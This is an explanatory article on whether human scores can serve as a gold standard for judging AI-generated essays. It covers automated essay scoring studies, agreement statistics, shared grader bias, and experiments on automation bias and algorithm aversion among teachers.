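# Human grader bias in scoring AI-generated text: whether manual scores can serve as a gold standard

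## Why a study of GPT essays did without human scores

Human grader bias is a systematic gap between the score a person gives a text and the score the text deserves under the grading criteria. A grader is anyone who assigns such a score, such as a teacher marking essays or a crowdworker paid to rate chatbot answers. Researchers usually treat human scores as the gold standard, the measurement they check others against, when they test whether a program scores essays well or whether a language model writes as well as a student. But graders may err more, or in a different direction, when a machine wrote the text. Scores that are usable for human writing would then be misleading for AI writing, and comparisons between the two would be wrong as a result.

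Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), most of them at the University of Notre Dame, met this problem early. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, they studied how automatic scoring programs treat essays by ChatGPT. They generated about 3,000 such essays and scored them with programs but no human graders.

### How a program scores an essay

Machine scoring of essays is much older than ChatGPT. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) starts from a 1966 paper by Ellis Page, who reported a high correlation between a computer's overall scores and those of human graders.

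Human graders give each essay a numerical score using a rubric, a written description of the work that earns each score. Under a rubric for a persuasive essay, the top score might go only to essays with a clear position, developed reasons and few errors, and a middling score to those with a clear position but thin support.

An essay-scoring model is a program that predicts the score a human grader would give an essay. Its developers train it on essays with human scores until its predictions come close to those scores, then test it on scored essays they had held back. The scores are the program's only information about quality. If the graders gave too much credit for length, a well-trained model will do the same, and this will count as accuracy in the test.

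Bevilacqua and colleagues used three types of model. Feature-based models work from measurable properties of a text, and theirs used word lists and the lengths of words and sentences, among other things. Commercial systems measure features such as grammar, style and word choice because a computer can do so easily. ETS, an American testing organisation that develops one of these systems, cautions that such features are often only indirect signs of quality in tasks about argument and reasoning. A student can write clean sentences around a poor argument. The older neural networks in the study, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent one (GRU), start from a fixed numerical representation of each word and learn patterns from there. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, the same family of networks as GPT. They represent a word differently according to its context, and had processed large collections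 of text, including Wikipedia and thousands of books, before the researchers trained them on scored essays.

An LLM judge, by contrast, is a general-purpose large language model that scores or compares texts on instruction, usually with no special training for the task. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, gave each judge the essay task, a description of the rating job, the rating criteria, the essay, and a request for a score on a stated scale. In one condition, it added three human essays with their human scores, one from each third of the score range. The 2023 study used no LLM judges. Both methods still depend on human scores, because an essay-scoring model learns from them and researchers check an LLM judge against them.

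### What the models made of GPT's essays

The human essays in the 2023 study came from two public collections. The Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) set contributed 12,977 essays by American pupils in grades seven to ten, and the other collection contributed 2,460 texts by learners of English who had taken a Cambridge exam. Together they made 15,437 essays on 68 prompts in six genres, including arguments, letters, stories and responses to a reading passage.

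A team of six wrote instructions for ChatGPT that were as close as possible to those the human writers had received. They gave it no sample essays, opened a new conversation each time, and collected ten answers to each version of a prompt. They cut any disclaimer ChatGPT put before a personal story or opinion. This produced 3,023 essays, 1,537 from GPT-3.5 and 1,486 from GPT-4, which declined two of the prompts.

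Bevilacqua and colleagues trained seven models on human essays only and rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. Their plots comparing human and GPT text show six of the models, but omit k-nearest neighbours, a feature-based model, for brevity.

BERT gave GPT-3.5 essays an average of 0.78 and human essays 0.68, a difference of about 15%. RoBERTa also scored GPT essays higher. The feature-based models scored human essays 10–15% higher; XGBoost, for instance, gave human essays 0.72 and GPT essays about 0.65. The CNN and the GRU scored human essays 26–32% higher. The models split the same way when the researchers added the GPT-4 essays, though BERT and RoBERTa favoured GPT-4 less than they had favoured GPT-3.5.

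The split varied by genre. All the models scored GPT higher on responses to a reading passage. On stories, BERT and RoBERTa put GPT about 15 points ahead on a hundred-point scale. The feature-based models, the CNN and the GRU marked GPT down most on arguments, letters, commentaries and suggestions.

These figures control for word count because GPT tended to write more than people did on the same prompt. Word count accounted for far more of the variation in scores than anything else Bevilacqua and colleagues measured. Its sum of squares, the usual measure of how much variation a factor explains, was 516, against 14 for the interaction between scoring model and type of author. They also plotted machine scores of GPT essays beside expert scores of the ASAP essays, without controlling for length. The GPT essays mostly scored higher in these plots, which included models that favoured human text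 in the main analysis. Length is not the only difference between the two comparisons, since the plots set machine scores against human ones. Still, a reader who thinks a longer essay deserves some of its extra credit has reason to be cautious about the 10–15% human advantage.

BERT and RoBERTa came closest to the human scores on both collections, which is some reason to prefer their scores where the models disagree. On the ASAP essays the margin was modest. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance, ranged from 0.57 for XGBoost to 0.71 for RoBERTa. On the Cambridge essays RoBERTa reached only 0.33, and the CNN and the GRU, the two models that rated GPT's essays least favorably, reached about 0.10 and 0.09. These results are a good reason to discount the CNN and the GRU, at least on that collection. They are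 a weaker reason to trust BERT's scores for GPT's essays, because every essay in the accuracy test had a human author, and a model that closely matches human scores on such essays can still be wrong about text unlike its training data.

Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest three explanations for the transformers' preference. The first is that BERT and RoBERTa break unfamiliar words into pieces, so they can handle text unlike their training essays, while the other models work from fixed lists of words or features. The second is that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT learned from overlapping sources, and BERT may score GPT's prose highly because it resembles text BERT has already processed. The extent of the overlap is uncertain because the full training data behind ChatGPT are not public. The third explanation is that BERT and RoBERTa are better at scoring and can recognise an essay's quality even when its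 source is new to them.

The last two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about BERT's extra ten points. If familiarity explains them, they are at least partly an artefact. If BERT is simply the better scorer, the GPT essays deserved them and the other models scored the essays too low.

To examine the role of vocabulary and familiarity, the researchers looked at BERT's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each word. BERT gave some weight to words that occurred only in GPT's essays, such as "bronte" and "antagonists", although none of them appeared in the scored essays it was trained on. This is consistent with an influence from its earlier training. But the words that best distinguished GPT's essays from human ones nearly always got more weight when they appeared in human essays. Attention weights could not have settled the question anyway. A model might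 draw on "antagonists" because the word is familiar, or because pupils who discuss antagonists tend to write better about novels.

The study did not test whether the GPT essays were really better. That would require a judgement of their quality from a source other than the seven models. Human scores were the obvious candidate, though they might not have been conclusive.

### The reason given for leaving graders out

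Bevilacqua and colleagues list the lack of human scores among the limitations at the end of their paper. They grant that hand scoring could help show how people perceive the quality of ChatGPT's text, but say that any manual assessment of GPT text could be "prone to human-automation biases". They base this claim on their own experience and give no data or citation.

This reason is weak and hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. All seven models learned from human scores, and the accuracy tests took human scores as correct, even though the group's review of earlier work describes human assessors as fallible and overworked. The group therefore treated graders as reliable enough to supply the right answers for 15,437 human essays but too unreliable to score 3,023 essays by GPT. That position is coherent if graders suffer from differential bias, meaning that their error is larger for AI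 text than for human text or runs in another direction. This may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and the paper has no evidence for it.

The sentence comes from the September 2023 preprint. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists a 36-page journal version in the March 2025 issue (*ACM Transactions on Information Systems, Volume 43*, 2025). Oketch and colleagues' follow-up, also from March 2025, assessed essays from six language models and again relied on machine scores, this time from LLM judges. It cites the 2023 result as evidence that BERT and RoBERTa may have a "familiarity bias", an explanation that human scores of the GPT essays might have helped to confirm or rule out.

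*AI-generated Essays* (2024), a study from ETS, did use human graders, and compared their scores for AI-generated essays with those of e-rater, ETS's own scoring engine. The problem of how to score such essays also arises in training new models. *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers can usefully add GPT's essays to the student essays used to train a scoring model. Each added essay needs a score, from a person or a machine, before it can be used this way.

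### Three things the phrase could mean

"Human-automation biases" is not a standard term, and the paper does not define it. It could refer to at least three different errors, which an experimenter can tell apart by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a grader's average score is S(c, p, a, m), where c is the essay's content, p is its polish, a is what the grader believes about its author, and m is any score a machine has suggested.

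The closest established term is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's recommendation in place of one's own check, including when the recommendation is wrong. To test for it, an experimenter gives every grader the same essay and the same information about its author, and varies only the suggested score. Half the graders might see a suggestion two points too high and half a suggestion two points too low. The bias is the difference

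S(c, p, a, m_high) − S(c, p, a, m_low),

which should be zero if graders check for themselves. The suggestions have to be wrong, because a grader who gives the same score as an accurate machine may have deferred to it or may have read the essay carefully.

This meaning fits the 2023 study badly. If Bevilacqua and colleagues had given the GPT essays to graders in the ordinary way, the graders would have seen an essay and a rubric, with no machine recommendation to defer to. Automation bias in the strict sense would require something more, such as graders seeing BERT's score beforehand or asking a chatbot for its opinion. The term could be stretched to cover graders who take the essay's claims on trust, since the essay is itself a machine's output. But a grader might trust those claims either because a machine wrote them, in which case the error comes from a belief about the author, or merely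 because they sound authoritative, in which case it comes from the prose.

A belief about the author produces source bias, a change in score that comes from what the grader thinks about who or what wrote the text. Here the experimenter keeps the essay identical to the last comma, shows no suggested score, and changes only the label. The bias is

S(c, p, "machine", none) − S(c, p, "human", none),

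and it can take either sign, since some graders may mark a machine down while others are impressed by it. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) used a test of this kind. Its graders could not tell human from AI text when they read it without labels, yet they strongly preferred whatever carried the label "Human Generated", and they went on doing so after the researchers had swapped the labels.

Surface bias needs neither a label nor a suggestion. It is a change in score that fluency, length, format or a confident tone causes beyond what these are worth under the criteria. The test takes one set of ideas and presents it in a plain version and a polished one, with the same information about the author. Since most rubrics do give some credit for good prose, the raw difference is not yet a bias. One has to subtract the credit R that the rubric allows for the better writing:

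S(c, p_polished, a, none) − S(c, p_plain, a, none) − R.

R is difficult to set because few rubrics give it as a number. An experimenter has to choose a value in advance or use a rubric that gives no credit for polish, and must also make sure that the polishing has not improved the argument.

In all three tests, each version of an essay should go to different, randomly assigned graders, because someone who has already scored one version cannot score another independently.

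Hand scores for the 2023 essays could not have separated source bias from surface bias without some such manipulation. The human essays, written by schoolchildren and learners of English, contained misspellings, strong feeling and words like "crappy" and "goofy", while the GPT essays had no misspellings and more literary vocabulary. A grader who read the two side by side would have seen a difference in polish that was also a strong hint about who wrote each essay. If that grader had then scored the GPT essays higher, the reason could have been better content, smoother prose or a guess about the author.

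## What a gold standard is, and when human scores can be one

The term gold standard comes from medicine, where researchers judge a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of an established one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) calls the established test the reference standard. A reference standard is a gold standard only if it correctly identifies everyone who has the disease and everyone who does not. Any other reference standard is imperfect, and relying on one biases the estimate of how well the new test works.

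Doctors also use the term more loosely, for the best test they can reasonably carry out. Human scores are at most a gold standard in this looser sense. Researchers often have no better evidence of quality, though few believe that graders never make mistakes. Researchers go wrong when they calculate a program's accuracy as though the human scores contained no error.

Dental research gives an idea of how much the choice of standard can matter. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the standard was experts' readings of the same images the program analysed. One company's software had a detection rate of 92.3% when the standard was two people's reading of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when specialists set the standard from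 three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in their patients and design, so the standard may not explain the whole gap. But some gap is to be expected, because experts and software that both work from the X-ray will miss many of the same lesions and agree that the teeth are healthy. In human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the lesions that an examination of the tissue confirmed.

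Essay graders and essay-scoring models also work from the same text, and there is no separate test, like a tissue examination, to check their scores against afterwards. Human scores have to meet three conditions to serve as the standard for comparing human and AI writing.

To serve as a gold standard, human scores must measure the intended quality. If a rubric is about argument, for example, the scores should not mainly reflect grammar. Even professional graders find this difficult. The University of Surrey's *Marking consistency* (2020) warns that graders have different ideas of what work at a given grade looks like and may reward qualities that the mark scheme does not mention.

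The scores must also be repeatable: another grader, or the same grader a month later, would give the text about the same score.

Finally, graders must have no differential bias. If they take half a point off every essay, they will still find the right gap between pupils' and GPT's scores, but not if they take it off only GPT's essays.

Ofqual's *Review of Quality of Marking Interim Report* (2013), from the regulator of exams in England, makes a similar distinction between accuracy and reliability. Ofqual says that candidates should get marks close to their "true" scores, and that this should hold whoever marks the work. It adds that there is no single accepted way to measure this.

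### Noise, shared bias and averaging

A simple model separates the errors that extra graders can cure from those they cannot:

score = quality + shared bias + individual noise.

In symbols, the score that grader j gives essay i is

x_ij = q_i + b + e_ij.

Here q_i is the score the essay deserves under the criteria, and b is the average amount by which graders of this kind score too high or too low. The noise e_ij is the remaining error, from causes such as a lapse in attention or a personal dislike of rhetorical questions. It differs from grader to grader and averages zero over many graders.

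Suppose an essay deserves 4.0 on a six-point scale, the graders' shared bias is −0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Three graders might give the essay 3.1, 3.4 and 4.0. Their average is 3.5, which is half a point too low even though the noise happened to cancel exactly.

If the graders' noise is independent, averaging the scores of n graders divides the noise's standard deviation by √n. With three graders, it falls to 0.6/√3, or about 0.35. The bias stays at −0.5 however many graders there are. The table extends the example to a set of essays whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1.2. The typical total error is √(bias² + noise²), and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays.

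| Graders averaged | Noise left | Bias left | Typical total error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.06 | −0.5 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |

A hundred graders would produce almost perfectly reliable scores that were all half a point too low.

### What agreement statistics can and cannot detect

Researchers rarely know q, so they cannot calculate b, but they can calculate how closely graders agree. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses the usual terms, validity for agreement with a gold standard and reliability for agreement with another grader. Both can be calculated the same way, so it is easy to mistake a reliability figure for evidence of validity.

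Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If one grader scores every essay one point lower than another grader, the correlation between their scores is 1, even though they never give the same essay the same score.

Cohen's kappa applies to categories, such as pass and fail, and corrects for the matches that chance would produce. Its formula is

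κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the proportion of cases on which the graders agree and P_e is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose two graders each fail 10 essays out of 100, and agree on 5 of the fails and 85 of the passes. They agree on 90% of essays. But two people who each failed a random tenth of the essays would agree on 82%, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Had each failed half the essays and agreed on 90% as before, kappa would have been 0.80.

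A low kappa can therefore mean that one category is rare rather than that the graders are careless. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a 2026 paper comparing people and language models at labelling texts, has four examples among the studies it re-examines. In these, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The human graders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, yet their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, was below 0.45. Some statisticians also reject the correction itself. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that kappa is calculated as if graders might always be guessing, so two experts get too little credit for both recognising that most cases belong to the same category.

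The intraclass correlation (ICC), the reliability figure in the table above, is the variation between essays divided by the total variation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) adds a term for each grader's severity to the model. Of the two main versions of the ICC, consistency leaves differences in severity out of the calculation, while absolute agreement counts them as error. If severity has a variance of 0.30 in the example, consistency stays at 1.44/(1.44 + 0.36) = 0.80, while absolute agreement falls to 1.44/(1.44 + 0.30 + 0.36) = 0.69. Consistency is enough for picking the ten best essays, but a pass mark requires absolute agreement.

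A clear gap between the two versions is a sign that some graders are harsher than others, but it can't reveal a bias that all of them share. Liljequist and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every grader's bias leaves every ICC unchanged. The calculation uses only differences among the scores, so the constant cancels out. Correlation is unaffected for the same reason. Kappa can change if the shift moves scores across a category boundary, but it won't necessarily fall.

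Shared bias that varies from essay to essay can raise agreement while making the scores less accurate. Suppose all the graders in the example give too much credit for length, and this adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.8 that is unrelated to quality. Because every grader makes the same error on the same essay, the ICC counts it as a real difference between essays. Agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.85 (2.08/2.44), but the correlation between one grader's scores and true quality drops from 0.89 to 0.77.

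*Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how hospitals and care homes assess nurses, describes nursing homes where independent assessors agreed well but their ratings clustered at the generous end. The review presents this as a sign that the assessors may have shared a bias.

### How closely human graders agree

Agreement between human graders is best documented for student work, where it varies widely. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues compared three LLM judges with the official marks on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026). Each assignment had only one official mark, so they took their human benchmark from older studies. In those studies, correlations between first and second graders on a British psychology degree ranged from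 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units and were lower for optional ones. For pairs of graders who marked university exam answers blind, correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

School exams show a similar spread. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which four experienced teachers marked biology answers by 290 candidates. The average correlation between two teachers' marks was 0.64. When the researchers averaged the marks in pairs, the correlation rose to 0.84, somewhat more than the 0.78 that the noise model predicts for separate pairs. In Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics an update*, the chance that a candidate receives the grade senior examiners would have given is 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature.

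Disagreement between graders limits how well any scoring program can appear to do. If two graders' scores correlate at 0.64 and differ only through independent noise of equal size, a perfect scorer would correlate at √0.64, or 0.80, with either of them. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that most agreement figures between LLM judges and people lay between 0.30 and 0.80. It did not average them, because the studies used different statistics and some reported only their best result. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well two human graders agree on the same essays. A correlation of 0.6 is good if two graders also reach 0.6, but poor if they reach 0.9.

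By this standard, the models in Corsi and colleagues' study did reasonably well at Cambridge, where the strongest had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human marks. The best correlations at Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, 0.43 and 0.46, were just below the human range. Yet the three models agreed closely with one another. The ICC for their average mark was 0.91 overall and highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks worst. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks did not reliably beat the best single model, and Corsi and colleagues conclude that a panel of models can "entrench a common bias".

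The models' "errors" are differences from one human mark, so if that mark was too generous, all three models will seem to have marked the assignment too low. When the researchers held the human mark constant to allow for this, the models' errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. The remaining correlation could reflect a shared mistake, or differences in quality that all three models detected and a single noisy human mark did not capture.

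Their finding about the spread of marks is more secure. When the human marks of two assignments differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. Noise in the human marks would make even a perfect scorer's marks look somewhat compressed, since some of the highest human marks are partly luck. But under the noise model, given the published correlations of 0.47 to 0.93, a perfect scorer's marks would still differ by about 5 to 9 points. So the models probably do spread their marks too narrowly, though less than the raw figures suggest.

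Human graders sometimes agree so little that their scores can hardly serve as a standard. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, a pilot study on questions in astronomy, people labelling the outcome of each question reached a kappa of 0.17, while two leading language models reached 0.60 with each other. The 2026 paper concludes that nobody can validate a judge against "a reference that does not exist". The models' higher agreement does not make their labels a substitute, since they may share a bias.

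Most of this evidence concerns human writing or marking schemes designed for it. In *Real-World Summarization*, however, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to compare short hotel highlights written by a language model with the full hotel descriptions, and to mark any passage that was misleading, wrong or impossible to verify. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, which contained obvious mistakes, although the researchers had run three pilots and offered a bonus for careful work. In-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32.

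Some of this was carelessness, which is noise. But Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers also marked a fact as an error when they could not quickly find it in a long description. That would be a bias, because it would push many workers' judgements in the same direction, and hiring more workers of the same kind would not remove it. The experts could discover the problem only because they could look up the facts, which is not possible for a criterion such as "develops ideas persuasively".

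### What researchers report about their graders

Papers often report too little for a reader to tell whether their human scores meet these conditions. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed human evaluations of longer machine-generated texts, such as summaries, stories and dialogue, in papers from the main computational linguistics conferences. They coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand against 20 criteria covering the task, the graders and the analysis. They coded leniently, giving a paper credit for any information on a criterion, however thin.

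The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria, although Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16. Nearly all the papers named the qualities being graded, such as coherence or relevance. Only about half explained the choice of qualities, and only about half included the guidelines the graders worked from. Without the guidelines, a reader cannot tell whether two papers that measured "coherence" measured the same thing.

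The papers also gave little information about repeatability. They most often used three graders, and 51% of those with more than one grader reported how well the graders agreed. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgements. Among papers that gave some information about who the graders were, 13% used their own authors. When such details are missing, other researchers have to take the scores on trust. The study may still have been done well, since a team may have written careful guidelines and left them out for lack of space.

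None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many texts a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The median sample was 170 texts. Suppose a study with the spread and noise of the earlier example divides 170 essays equally between human and AI authors and gives each essay to one grader. A true difference of half a point would reach statistical significance only about two times in three, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the machine writes as well as people.

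Researchers also use human scores to check LLM judges. At the EMNLP conference, the share of papers that had people and LLM judges assess the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used human scores this way. In their own survey, good agreement was hard to achieve even on factual questions about a paper. After three weeks of training, their coders agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The test covered only five papers, and a later passage of the article gives slightly different figures.

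### Can readers be wrong together?

All of this assumes that a text has a quality which graders can get wrong. For a disease or a hotel's location that is obvious. For writing it is open to challenge, and the challenge threatens the whole idea of a shared bias:

1. Writing quality is not a hidden fact behind the text. For a text to be well written just is for competent readers to judge it well written.
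2. Graders are competent readers.
3. So a text is worth whatever graders jointly judge it to be worth.
4. A shared bias would be a gap between their joint judgement and what the text is worth.
5. So there is no shared bias. Individual graders can stray from the rest, but averaging deals with that.

The argument is valid, and exam boards' practice fits its first premise. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes how senior examiners choose some answers and decide a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then slip these answers into other examiners' work to check their marking. The right mark is the one the senior examiners gave. In a later update, Ofqual concedes that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, which would make English marking somewhat better than the figure of 0.52 suggests.

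But exam boards do not treat just any group of readers as authoritative. *Marking consistencies*, another study of examiners, compared each person's marks with two standards, the principal examiner's mark and the median of all the examiners' marks. Where these differ, anyone who defines quality as what competent readers judge it to be has to say which readers they mean.

The first premise is also too broad. Rubrics often cover whether claims are accurate and whether evidence supports a conclusion, and neither depends on what readers believe. The crowdworkers who marked correct hotel facts as errors would have been wrong even if they had all agreed. The premise is most plausible for qualities like grace, wit and clarity, which seem to depend on how the text affects readers.

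Even there, the argument depends on graders being the right kind of reader, which is its weakest point. David Hume defended a view close to the first premise in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He held that beauty is not a quality in things themselves, but that some judgements of taste are still better than others. For Hume, the standard is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense and delicate taste, are practised, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. He thought such judges were rare. He also asked critics to put aside any friendship or enmity towards the author.

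On Hume's account, actual readers can agree with one another and still be wrong, because they may all share a prejudice that a true judge would lack. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone else misses both flavors and laughs at the two men, until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

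An experiment can test whether graders of AI text are prejudiced in this way, as *Human Bias in the Face of AI* did by swapping labels. If quality were simply what those graders judged it to be, changing a text's label would have made the text better or worse. A defender of the argument might accept this and say that authorship is part of a work's value. That is reasonable for a memoir or a love letter, where it matters that someone meant the words, but not for an essay scored on a rubric that covers only position, reasons, evidence and language, which are the same under either label.

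The defender could instead say that quality is what readers would judge it to be if they were free of prejudice. This is a better view, but it no longer supports the defender's conclusion, because actual scores are then only evidence of what unprejudiced readers would say, and that evidence can be biased.

The objection does hold for more modest claims. Alkhattab and Bokhary argue that experts' readings of dental X-rays are an adequate standard for a program that claims only to find what is visible on the image. Similarly, a study that measures which texts readers like, with their labels attached, can treat the readers' average judgement as the answer. But a study of which texts are better under a rubric needs some reason to believe that its graders would have given the same scores regardless of who wrote the texts.

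## Graders who see a machine's score first

The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people who worked with computerised aids and used the term for the habit of relying on the computer's output instead of looking for information oneself.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five of these studies, Skitka distinguished two errors that the habit can cause. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite other evidence, as when a program suggests a 5 for an essay that deserves a 3 and the teacher enters 5. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, a program that is supposed to highlight factual mistakes might fail to highlight an invented quotation, and a teacher who would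 otherwise have noticed it might miss it too.

Automation complacency, a related problem, means paying too little attention to what an automated system is doing. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. They found both complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices, so hiring experienced graders does not by itself prevent them.

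### A computer aid with twelve planted failures

In one of the founding experiments, 80 students flew eight short sessions on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They also had to press a button at each of 100 events, when the symbol passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

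The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it, who had been watching the gauges, missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which students could have detected by looking at the map or the gauges. They followed 3.92 of these on average. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

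The students made these errors even though they did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it had announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as cause for alarm about cockpit design. Yet students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. An airline might accept the errors the aid caused in return for better overall performance. But a researcher who used the students' responses to estimate how often the aid was wrong would have been badly misled, because the students followed about two in three of its wrong instructions.

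Skitka also tested safeguards with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor a prompt to verify each instruction affected either kind of error. Teaching students about the two errors during training seemed to help, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

The experiment gave no one wrong instructions from a person, a gap that matters for graders. The students may have deferred to the aid because it was a computer, or they may have been willing to follow anyone who offered them an answer.

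### Is it the machine or the number?

People can be swayed by a number even if they don't trust its source. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect they called anchoring. A grader who sees "5" beside an essay may therefore give a score closer to 5, whether the number came from a program, a colleague or a misprint.

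There is also evidence of the opposite tendency, to distrust a machine's judgement and favour a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015, when they found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms the human alternative.

To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary the supposed source of the suggestion as well as the suggestion itself. With all else the same, let S(m, s) be the average score when the grader sees a suggestion m from a source s. The pull of suggestions from that source is

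P(s) = S(m_high, s) − S(m_low, s).

P(machine) is the measure of automation bias introduced earlier. P(machine) − P(human) is the extra weight graders give a suggestion because a machine made it. If this difference is zero, graders treat a program's score as they would a colleague's, and if it is negative, they are averse to algorithms.

A grader can show automation bias and algorithm aversion at once. Suppose that raising a suggested score by four points raises a grader's own score by 1.5 points when the suggestion comes from a program and by 2 points when it comes from a colleague. This grader trusts programs less than people, but a wrong suggestion from a program can still distort the score considerably.

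### Greek teachers and a mark of five out of ten

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece one student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, together with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They told half the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

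The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. The teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark themselves. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, while for the others only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The 5 was therefore too harsh or too lenient, and a teacher who accepted it would be three points off in either case. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one, whether above or below it.

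| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left a larger error uncorrected if they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues put the increase in error at 22%, but the raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%.

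The two figures differ because random assignment makes groups alike only on average, so one group can by chance contain more teachers from subjects or counties where people correct wrong marks more fully. Comparing teachers within the same subject area and county raises the difference from 0.20 to 0.26. Allowing for age, education, usual leniency and other traits raises it to 0.30, which is 22% of the average error under the colleague's label. This suggests the AI group happened to include somewhat more teachers inclined to correct a harsh mark. The adjustment is reasonable, and all three differences are in the same direction. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the interval around the adjusted figure runs from roughly 8% to 36%.

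Under either label, the remaining error was much larger than the label's effect. There were few correct answers to count, yet teachers' marks were still about 1.4 points from the fair mark when a colleague had supposedly been too harsh, and 1.9 when the colleague had supposedly been too lenient. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it's unclear how much of this error came from the suggested 5. Some teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10, and several wrote that they take a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or home life into account.

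When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues conclude that deference to AI depends on the direction of its error, and they report a statistically significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases in a model that combines the two. Their conclusion is less secure than the result for harsh marks. The interval for lenient marks includes +0.30, the effect found for harsh ones. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.41 between them would have a standard error of about 0.28 and would not be significant by the usual standard. They come from the same counties, so they are not fully independent, but the calculation is a reason for caution.

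### What the teachers thought of the AI

The teachers rated the AI below the human colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, by as much as two points on an eleven-point scale when it was lenient. At the end of the survey, they were on balance unwilling to let AI grade and doubtful that it would be ethical. They deferred to a harsh AI mark more than these answers would suggest, but they did not say that they trusted the AI more. The headline of Monash University's press statement about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore misleading.

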